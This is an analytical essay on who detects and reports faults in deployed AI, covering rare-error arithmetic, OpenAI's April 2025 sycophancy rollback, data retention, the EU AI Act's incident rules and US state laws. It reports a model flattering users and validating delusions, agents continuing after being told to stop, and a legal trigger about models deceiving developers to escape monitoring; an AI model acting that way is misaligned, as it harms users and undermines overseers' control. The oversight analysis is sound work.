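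Most of these clauses concern what users do with the model. They are much less clear about who should look for harm the model does to users. If a borrower asks about her loan and the model gives her a wrong figure, neither she nor the bank has broken a usage policy. The bank is "responsible" for the activity in a broad sense, but no clause requires it to check the model's arithmetic or requires the developer to search its logs for similar mistakes.

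### A fault too rare for one deployer to notice

Simple arithmetic shows why it matters who can pool the evidence. Suppose a hosted model has 500 deployers, each using it 20,000 times a month, and it states a badly wrong repayment figure at random, once in every 100,000 uses.

Each deployer should expect 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 cases a month, or one every five months. If cases are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none in a month is e^−0.2, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of seeing at least one case, and the chance of seeing two or more is less than 2%. One odd answer in 20,000 looks like a fluke, and a busy bank would probably correct the figure and apologise without investigating further.

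Together, the 500 deployers use the model 10 million times a month, and their traffic contains about 100 cases. In a typical month, about 90 deployers see at least one case, and most of those see only one.

A deployer cannot count on seeing the pattern by waiting, because the model may change first. OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year after launching it in ChatGPT. If the hosted model changed that often, a deployer would see an average of half a case between updates, and each new version might have different faults.

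The developer has the 100 cases on its computers but still has to find them. If it read a random 1% of the traffic, it would read 100,000 conversations and expect to find one case. If it built a classifier that caught 90% of the wrong figures and raised a false alarm on only one good answer in 1,000, the classifier would flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 good answers. Staff would then read more than 100 conversations for each fault they found. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large volumes of alerts already burden the people who have to check them.

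A good report from a single deployer could save the developer much of this work and make its access to all the traffic more useful. If the bank reported that the model had lost track of a figure after 40 messages, the developer could search only long conversations about money.

### A fault that only one deployer can recognise

The deployer is better placed to notice a fault caused by its own settings. Suppose the bank's records store repayments on some older loans as four-weekly amounts, but the bank instructs the model to present every amount as monthly. If a borrower asks about one of these loans once in every 1,000 uses, the bank has 20 cases a month, enough for its complaints team to notice. In the developer's pooled traffic of 10 million uses, those 20 cases amount to two per million, a fifth as common as the rare fault in the model itself.

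The bank's rate of 1,000 per million would stand out if the developer looked at each customer separately, but the developer would first have to recognise the answers as wrong. The model accurately repeated the number it received, and nothing in the conversation shows that the number covered four weeks. So the developer can prevent the harm from one fault most cheaply, and the bank can do so for the other, even though both faults give a borrower the wrong figure.

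Some harm does not show in the text. If a triage assistant wrongly rates a patient with chest pain as low urgency, the answer looks like thousands of correct ones. The developer can't detect the error from its logs, whether the fault is in the model or in one hospital's settings, because the logs don't record what happens to the patient. A settings fault would still give its hospital 20 cases to investigate. But if a rare fault in the model harmed 100 patients a month across 500 hospitals, each hospital would have an average of 0.2 cases a month, and the developer would see only 100 ordinary-looking answers. To find the fault, somebody would have to combine patients' outcomes from many hospitals.

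### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. As both developer and deployer, OpenAI had the test results, the details of the change and the traffic, but it still missed the problem before release. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a company's account of its own mistake, though an unusually frank one.

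OpenAI adjusts its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and follows the company's published rules for model behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

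The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the pre-launch checks tested for it. OpenAI relied on the test results and the user trial, and released the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published rules had an entire section against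 sycophancy, but the company did not check each new model against it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT praising almost any idea, and even supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed that nobody could have rolled back an open model in the same way.

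According to Willison (2025), a blog on software and AI, ChatGPT used a custom version of GPT-4o, so firms that rented OpenAI's models for their own products may have avoided the update. If it had reached a company with a life-coaching app, that company would have learned little about it from OpenAI. OpenAI did not announce the change in advance because it expected it to be subtle, and its release notes contained little detail. One well-known hacker claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which he compared with those in place after the rollback to work out what might have caused the problem, but a coaching company should not need to do that.

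The coaching company's own figures could have misled it too. Its customers would have enjoyed the flattery, so their ratings might well have risen, as ratings did in OpenAI's trial. But the fault was common enough for one deployer to find. If someone had told the company about the update in advance, an employee could have asked the model the same 50 questions before and after the change and compared the answers in an afternoon.

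OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It also admitted it had been slow to notice how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier. Tests before release could not have covered a use that had hardly begun, so the developer had to keep learning how people used the product.

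### Confidential records

Many deployers have good reasons not to let developers see all their traffic, even if seeing more would help developers find more faults. The bank's conversations contain details of borrowers' debts, and a law firm's contain its clients' secrets. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* records practical objections from more than 100 customers. A firm that lets a supplier store its data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts, and rules on material such as drug-safety reports limit who may read it.

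Removing names does not fully protect people's privacy, because attackers can sometimes identify them from the remaining data. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible but admit that this can leave investigators without the detail they need to trace a fault.

Deployers also have commercial secrets. A software firm's instructions to the model may be a large part of its product, and the model's developer may offer a competing one. Anthropic says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without permission, but customers can do little to check this. Developers have secrets too. A full account of how a model changed could help a competitor copy it, and details of the safety classifiers could help an attacker evade them.

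In June 2026, Anthropic decided that the danger of misuse outweighed some of these objections and began to require 30 days' storage of conversations with its most capable models, including those of most customers that had previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and software that checks each request separately without storing it can't detect the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can read a conversation in certain cases, such as when the company's systems flag it, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do.

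Anthropic's argument is convincing for cyberattacks but weaker as a reason for storing everything to find ordinary faults. To find the wrong repayment figures, the developer needs to know how many there were and under what conditions, but it does not need most borrowers' names or personal histories. The bank does not want to hand over thirty days of full conversations, and the developer would need a longer record to find harm that takes months to appear.

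### Looking for patterns without reading the text

OpenAI responded in August 2026 with a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), a customer's conversations stay on computers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related conversations together. If these systems find a problem, OpenAI receives only the problem's category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose whether to share the conversation.

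Anthropic announced its own version the following month. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic runs the detection software over a rolling window of traffic. The software sends its alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to find staff to handle those alerts. The large American banks that helped Anthropic design the system have security teams for this, but a small firm may not, and its alerts could go unread.

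Both companies designed these systems mainly to catch misuse, although OpenAI also mentions agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop. The method could also help find faults. For example, a developer could send its deployers a small program that flags conversations in which the model contradicts a figure it gave earlier, and each deployer could send back a count. But a program that examines only text would still miss events the text doesn't record, such as what happens to the patient in the waiting room.

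### Logs, reports and notice of changes

Better records would help with complaints that arrive late. Each request could carry an identification number that both firms keep. The developer would record the model version, and the bank would record its instructions, its settings and the documents the system looked up. In October, the two firms could then reconstruct May's conversation without the developer having stored the borrower's words. The EU's AI Act has its own logging rules for high-risk systems. Elsewhere, a deployer usually has to arrange such records itself. For example, the audit logs that OpenAI provides to firms renting its models cover administrative events, such as changes to users and settings, but not prompts or answers.

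Deployers also need somewhere to report the problems they find. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Only six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and eight clearly offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, though developers may do more than they publish. Bug bounties often concern security, and a form that asks for a software vulnerability will not suit a bank employee reporting a wrong repayment figure.

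Sidhu and colleagues suggest that a first report should ask only for what the sender can reasonably know, such as which system was involved, what people were using it for, what harm followed and what might have caused it. The sender would mark each item as known, estimated or unknown and add details later. The report should also say how many times the deployer used the system, the kind of total that was missing in the Ford police car case. It also has to reach someone who can act on it, which the letter about Textron's golf cars did not.

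Giving notice of changes is even easier. A developer can announce a new version, describe known problems and leave the old one running while customers test its replacement. OpenAI already offers some models in dated versions, which should let a deployer choose when to switch. But a deployer that stays on an old version also keeps its faults, as many of Epic's customers did with the original sepsis model. The developer should therefore set a date for withdrawing the old version, and move it forward if it discovers a serious danger.

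When the text does not show the harm, deployers could count outcomes themselves, as four health systems did when they tested Epic's newer model and shared only their results. In the repayment example, each deployer could compare the model's figures with the borrowers' next bills, then tell the developer each month how often it had used the model and how often the figure was wrong. The totals would show the rare fault as about 100 cases in 10 million uses. The bank with the four-weekly loans would stand out with 20 cases, because hardly any other deployer would have more than two. Each borrower's conversation would stay with the firm she dealt with. But someone would first have to notice a wrong bill and report it for the deployers to know what to count.

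## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act: how the law divides monitoring

The European Union's AI Act sets some of the rules for exchanging evidence about high-risk systems, rather than leaving them all to contracts. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime, and the deployer must monitor its operation and report problems. A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or ranking emergency calls. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

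Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act to postpone them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

### Who does what

The Act gives both firms a part in each of the four jobs that people call monitoring.

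| Job | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Collects and analyses data on performance (Article 72) | Monitors the system using the provider's instructions (Article 26) |
| Finding the cause | Investigates, with the deployer's help where relevant (Articles 20 and 73) | Keeps logs for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Warning | Writes the instructions, tells deployers about breaches and reports serious incidents (Articles 13, 20 and 73) | Informs the provider and the authorities (Article 26) |
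| Correcting | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system (Article 20) | Suspends use (Article 26) |

Article 72 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect data on the AI system's performance and use it to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The amount of monitoring required depends on the technology and the risks. A provider that only waited for complaints might break EU law even if its conduct would satisfy an American court.

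Article 13 covers the instructions for use, the provider's main warning to deployers. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also describe how staff should oversee the system and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. A provider that knew its system did worse for people speaking through an interpreter would therefore have to tell deployers.

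Under Article 26, the deployer must follow these instructions, put competent and trained people in charge of oversight, and monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the deployer suspects that the system endangers people even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products already on sale. The deployer must also keep any automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

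Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell its other deployers. The Act imposes the kind of recall duty that the Kansas court refused to create in the cultivator case. These duties depend on the system breaking the rules. If a system complies but still proves dangerous, Article 20 expressly requires only an investigation and a report to the authorities and any body that certified the system. The gap may be small in practice, since a serious new fault would often mean that the instructions misstated the system's accuracy or risks, which would itself break the rules.

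### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties through its own actions. Article 25 treats a firm as the provider in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on sale, although the two firms can divide the duties differently by contract.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
3. It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

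The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). If a European provider advised hospitals to train a model on their own data, as Epic did, and had included local training in its original assessment, a hospital that followed the advice should remain a deployer. A hospital that retrained a model on its own initiative could become the provider and have to take on the provider's paperwork. The rule makes sense, because the original provider cannot vouch for a model that somebody else has changed. But it may discourage the most capable deployers from fixing faults themselves.

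The third situation could surprise firms. If an employer starts using a general writing assistant to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system and must monitor it, document it and report serious incidents, even if it knows little about how the assistant works. The assistant's developer is no longer the provider of that particular system but must cooperate. The Digital Omnibus specified that this includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing.

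None of this applies if the original company has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could leave the employer with all the duties and no right to the information it needs to carry them out. The exemption is fair to a company that never wanted its product used in hiring and does not know that anyone is using it that way, but it is harder to defend when the company's sales staff have been showing the product to recruiters.

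Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a similar limit on a related duty, which suppliers of parts for a high-risk system owe to its provider. He argues that a supplier should be able to rule out high-risk uses, but that its declaration should not protect it if it has a contract concerning such a system and its conduct shows that it accepted the use. Schnurr wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, gave support or input to the series. Large suppliers have an interest in keeping these duties narrow, but this proposal would also stop them from avoiding the duty through a declaration alone.

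### A missed fire call

Suppose a city's fire service uses software that ranks emergency calls. On 1 March 2028 a caller reports a faint smell of burning. The software gives the call a low priority, the crew arrives late and a resident dies. On 3 March a supervisor listens to the recording and suspects that the ranking caused the delay.

The fire service must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on these reports takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the same thing could happen again in normal use, the service must also stop using the software and have its dispatchers rank the calls.

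The provider receives the message on 4 March. Under Article 73, it must report the death to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link, and no later than 14 March, 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. If the resident had survived with serious injuries, the limit would be 15 days. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power station, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's shared interests across several EU countries. These are maximums, so a provider that confirms the link on the second day cannot wait until the tenth day. It may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

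The death can still count even though the software did not start the fire and a dispatcher may have approved the ranking, because the Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly. The test in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is whether the harm would have happened, or would probably have happened, without the malfunction. In one of its examples, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft excludes harm from unexpected errors by users, for instance if the dispatcher had sent the crew to the wrong street. A provider might blame the user too readily, but the authority also hears from the fire service and can compare the two accounts.

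The Act is less clear about whose awareness starts the 10 days. They run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the fire service's awareness counts, the provider's deadline is 13 March. That is only a day's difference here, but if the service had waited two weeks to share the recording, the provider would have missed the deadline before it knew anything was wrong. In the Commission's draft, all three limits run from the provider's awareness, although a passage on critical infrastructure mentions the "provider/deployer". The fairer reading is that the deployer's awareness matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself. On either reading, no deadline starts if nobody connects the death with the ranking.

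After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include updating the software involved, overwriting data and altering log files. This restriction is hard to reconcile with Article 20, which requires immediate correction. If the ranking software runs on the provider's computers, an overnight fix could erase the version that ranked the call. The provider should save a copy of that version, notify the authority and then install the fix.

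The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. These can include ordering a withdrawal or recall if nothing else would remove a serious risk (Karathanasis, 2024, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*). The authority must also notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no action. Whether the resident's family can claim compensation depends instead on national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

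### When the provider does not answer

Suppose instead that the fire service emails the provider on 3 March and gets no reply. When a deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 26 applies the reporting rules to the deployer "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes). Under the draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours. The fire service would then have to file the report itself by 13 March.

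This rule gets a report to the authority even if the provider has gone bankrupt or closed for the weekend. But Article 73 also requires an investigation and corrective action, and the fire service cannot examine or repair the provider's model. It can stop using the software, preserve its logs and describe what happened, and the final guidance should make clear that this is enough. The guidance should also confirm that the provider remains responsible once it reads the fire service's message. Nothing in Article 26 releases the provider from its duties, and releasing it would give providers a reason to ignore such messages.

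The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have issued one by early December, so the 24-hour rules remain proposals.

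### Looking where the provider points

Because the deployer monitors on the basis of the provider's instructions, the provider largely decides what the deployer looks for. For example, a hospital that monitored Epic's original sepsis model using Epic's own definition of sepsis might well have found the accuracy Epic had promised and missed that many of the alerts came too late to be useful.

Article 13 sets a minimum for the instructions, but its list does not expressly include which failures a deployer should watch for or how many should prompt a report. A provider also has a motive to keep the instructions vague, because it will then receive fewer awkward reports. It has a motive to make them impossibly strict too, for example by telling dispatchers to recheck every ranking, because it can then blame the deployer when something goes wrong.

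A deployer must report a serious incident whatever the instructions say, and a regulator can object to instructions that leave out a foreseeable danger. A deployer may also test more than the provider asks, as the University of Michigan did with the sepsis model, but Article 26 doesn't require it to look for faults that the instructions don't mention.

The provider depends on evidence that it has no clear right to receive. Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources, while Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither article specifies which data deployers should send or how often. The fire service knows which low-priority calls turned out to be serious fires. If it reports only deaths, the provider cannot work out how often the software fails and, as with drug side effects, cannot treat a lack of reports as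 proof of safety.

One argument for flexible wording is that the same article has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and fire calls, and no single list of data would suit them all. The provider can also put reporting terms in its contract. But a small software company may not be able to impose them on a large city, and if a provider has hundreds of small customers, few of them may have staff to collect the figures.

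### Police forces and banks

Police forces do not have to give the provider their "sensitive operational data". The Act defines this as operational data about preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes, where disclosing the data could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exemption does not cover all police data, and it is justified, since a provider of face recognition software should not know whom detectives are about to arrest. But the provider may need the details of a false match to find the fault.

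Supervision by regulators partly makes up for this. Police who use AI to identify people from recordings must document each use and send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, though again without the sensitive data. Those authorities may notice a problem but cannot retrain the software. A force could usually tell the supplier how many false matches it had found, and under what lighting or camera conditions, without naming any suspect. Requiring such summaries would be better than leaving each force to decide what it can safely share.

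The Act has special monitoring rules for banks. A bank that deploys a high-risk system fulfils its monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. A bank that is the provider of a credit-scoring system may build the AI monitoring plan into its existing procedures, but only if they achieve an equivalent level of protection, a condition that does not apply to banks as deployers.

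Banks already have risk departments, and a second set of procedures for the same software could waste their time. But a bank's internal controls may be better at catching loans that borrowers fail to repay than loans it wrongly refused. If a model gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods who would have repaid, the bank loses a little business and may never notice. Article 26 at least limits the exemption to monitoring, so it seems a bank that identified such a pattern would still have to report a serious incident.

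### What counts as serious

Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Karathanasis criticised this part of the Act for leaving "serious" vague. He expected national authorities to judge severity case by case and feared they would reach different answers. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely complained that the definition makes it hard to build a reporting procedure.

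The Commission's draft addresses some of this criticism. For example, it counts a stay in hospital as serious harm to health and gives detailed tests for when damage to infrastructure is irreversible. For fundamental rights, it would limit reports to significant interference "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission argues that authorities would otherwise receive reports that require no action.

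That limit is a problem for deployers because an employer that discovers one unfair rejection among 40 applicants cannot tell whether the software has unfairly rejected thousands of people elsewhere. The provider might be able to tell, but only if employers report single cases to it. The draft also describes the reporting system as an early warning of harmful patterns, which begin with cases that look isolated. It would be better to let deployers report single cases to the provider and apply the large-scale test only to the provider's report to the authority.

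The Act is also weaker than medical device law on near misses. Karathanasis notes that the EU's device rules cover incidents that "might have led" to a death, whereas the AI Act's definition requires actual harm. If a neighbour had put out the fire before the crew arrived, Article 73 would not require a report. The fire service would still have to inform the provider and the authority under Article 26 if it saw a continuing risk, but it might attribute the episode to luck and not look into it further.

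Karathanasis warned of "notification overload" for firms that have to report one event under several laws. He would have preferred the authorities that already receive such reports to pass them on. The Act instead limits Article 73 to breaches of fundamental-rights law when another EU law imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of an Annex III system. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices.

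If the hospital triage assistant counts as a medical device, for example, a death would be reported through the device reporting system. If the assistant systematically gave lower priority to patients who needed an interpreter, the provider might also have to report discrimination under the AI Act. The two reports could go to different authorities, each of which would see only part of the problem. The Commission's draft form has a space to list reports made under other laws, which should help if the authorities talk to each other.

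### Suppliers behind the provider

If the fire-call software runs on a rented language model, the provider may need the model developer's records to find the cause of the death. Schnurr points out that Article 73 requires the provider to cooperate with the authorities but places no equivalent duty on its suppliers. He adds that a provider that uses a model over the internet typically cannot see the supplier's logs.

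The supplier's duty to help comes from Article 25, which requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this covers. Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, except for general-purpose models, whose developers also have separate duties. Schnurr thinks these agreements should provide for urgent requests after an incident. He also wants suppliers to pass on news of incidents in other systems that use the same component, which would let the fire service learn of a fault that an ambulance service had already found.

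Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then get what it needed from its own suppliers. He reasons that an AI agent may call on a search engine while it is running, without the search company knowing that its service is part of a hiring decision. The limit is sensible for the search company but riskier for a model developer that sells through an intermediary, because a request for records would have to pass through every contract in between. If one of those contracts doesn't cover incidents, the request may stop there. Schnurr also suggests that industry set up a shared incident database, as aviation has done, which would give firms another way to learn of a fault when the chain of contracts fails.

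### Guidance still to come

The provider's monitoring system must follow a written plan, which is part of the AI system's technical documentation. The Act originally called for a binding template for this plan by February 2026. After the Digital Omnibus, the Commission instead has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, three months before the first high-risk duties start. Providers will probably have to draft their plans before they see the template.

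The Commission has also yet to issue guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers and on responsibilities along the supply chain. It planned to write them during 2026, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the 167-page draft guidelines open for comment until June 2026 dealt only with which systems are high-risk.

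The Digital Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some duties for AI in Annex I products if existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. The limits can affect the instructions for use, corrective action and the division of duties along the supply chain, but not the deployer's duties, post-market monitoring or incident reporting. A hospital would still have to monitor a device on the basis of its instructions, even if device law rather than Article 13 determined their content.

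The Commission could use the template for the monitoring plan to strengthen the weak link between Articles 26 and 72. It could ask each provider to list the outcome data it needs from deployers, how often it needs the data and what it will do if the data doesn't arrive. For the fire-call software, the data might be a monthly count of low-priority calls that turned out to be serious fires, and the total number of calls ranked. The provider could then put the same request in its instructions, which would give the fire service a legal reason under Article 26 to answer it.

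## General-purpose models built into other firms' products

The fire-call software may well run on a language model that its maker rents from another company. Since 2 August 2025, a separate chapter of the EU AI Act has covered such companies as providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many other firms' products. These providers must tell the firms that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models must also track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. But the chapter does not expressly require a provider that learns of an incident to tell the other firms using the same model.

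### What a firm can find out about the model it uses

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep two sets of documents up to date. One covers the model's training and testing and the results of its evaluations, and the authorities can ask for it. The other is for firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

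The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set. They include the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable use policy, its size, its licence, the longest input it accepts and, where applicable, information about its training data. The list does not mention test results or known faults. The software firm behind the hospital triage assistant could therefore receive every item without learning that the model does worse on notes that mention an interpreter.

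The general requirement of a "good understanding" should close this gap for faults the provider knows about, though the Act also lets the provider protect its trade secrets. It helps much less with faults nobody has found, because Article 53 doesn't require the provider to look for them after release.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show that they comply, is a little more helpful. If a firm building on a model asks for further information it needs to understand the model's limits, a provider that has signed the Code should normally answer within 14 days. The software firm could use this to ask about interpreters, but it would have to suspect the problem first. The hospital buys a finished system, so it has no such right and has to rely on the software firm to pass on what it learns.

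A firm that doesn't get its documents can complain to the European Commission, which has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for the reasons for the complaint, supporting evidence and the complainant's identity. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may still hesitate to accuse the supplier its whole product depends on.

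Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documents unless the model is in the most capable class. The exemption requires a free licence and public information about the model's parameters, architecture and use. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) does not count a licence as free if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users.

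The reasoning is that anyone can inspect an open model. But inspecting a file of several billion numbers doesn't show how the model performs for patients who need an interpreter. The software firm would have to test that itself, without a right to see the original developer's test results.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could affect the EU market or society as a whole, and could spread through the firms that use the model. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will.

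Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires these providers to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's guidelines say that providers must continue the work on systemic risk throughout the model's lifetime, including after other firms start using it.

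The Code's safety chapter suggests that providers gather evidence after release from user feedback, reporting channels and log analysis that protects privacy. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, providers also commit to looking for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and to giving downstream developers and users a clear way to report them.

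The deadlines for a first report resemble those for high-risk systems: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The Code adds a 5-day limit for a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters. The provider then updates the report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The report should set out the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause.

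A provider often can't establish the root cause without records that the hospital or the software firm holds. The Code binds only the model providers that sign it, so it cannot require the hospital or the software firm to use the reporting channel. Once the high-risk rules apply, their reporting duties would help, but a firm whose product is not high-risk would usually have no equivalent duty.

The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting. Its template for these reports makes clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal. That may reassure a provider's lawyers about action by the regulator, but probably less about a lawsuit from the family of a patient who died.

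Most large American developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. Signing is optional, and a company that stays out must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. About three weeks after its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission asked several companies about their safety practices. They reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to an interview in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

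### Incident reports in California and New York

Two American states also require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, but their laws concentrate on catastrophes. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

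- Someone gains access to the model's parameters, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer in order to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

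A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The main difference for incident reports is that New York's deadline is shorter.

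| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk that have signed the Code | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What triggers a report | Serious incidents, including a single death | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
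| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| Role of deployers | No duty, but the provider should offer them a way to report | No duty, but any member of the public may report to the state | No duty |

The European and American triggers for reporting differ widely, as the triage assistant shows. Suppose a wrong ranking leads to one patient's death. A provider that follows the Code would have to report the model's part in it within 10 days. In California the same death would probably not have to be reported, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. A developer could obey both American laws without ever setting up a way to learn about ordinary faults in hospitals or banks.

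The narrow triggers make sense because state emergency officials can respond to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid but would have little use for thousands of reports about wrong answers. New York's shorter deadline helps less than it seems to, because it starts only once the developer knows what happened. If the first signs appear in a customer's records, the developer may not find out for months, and neither law requires the customer to tell the developer.

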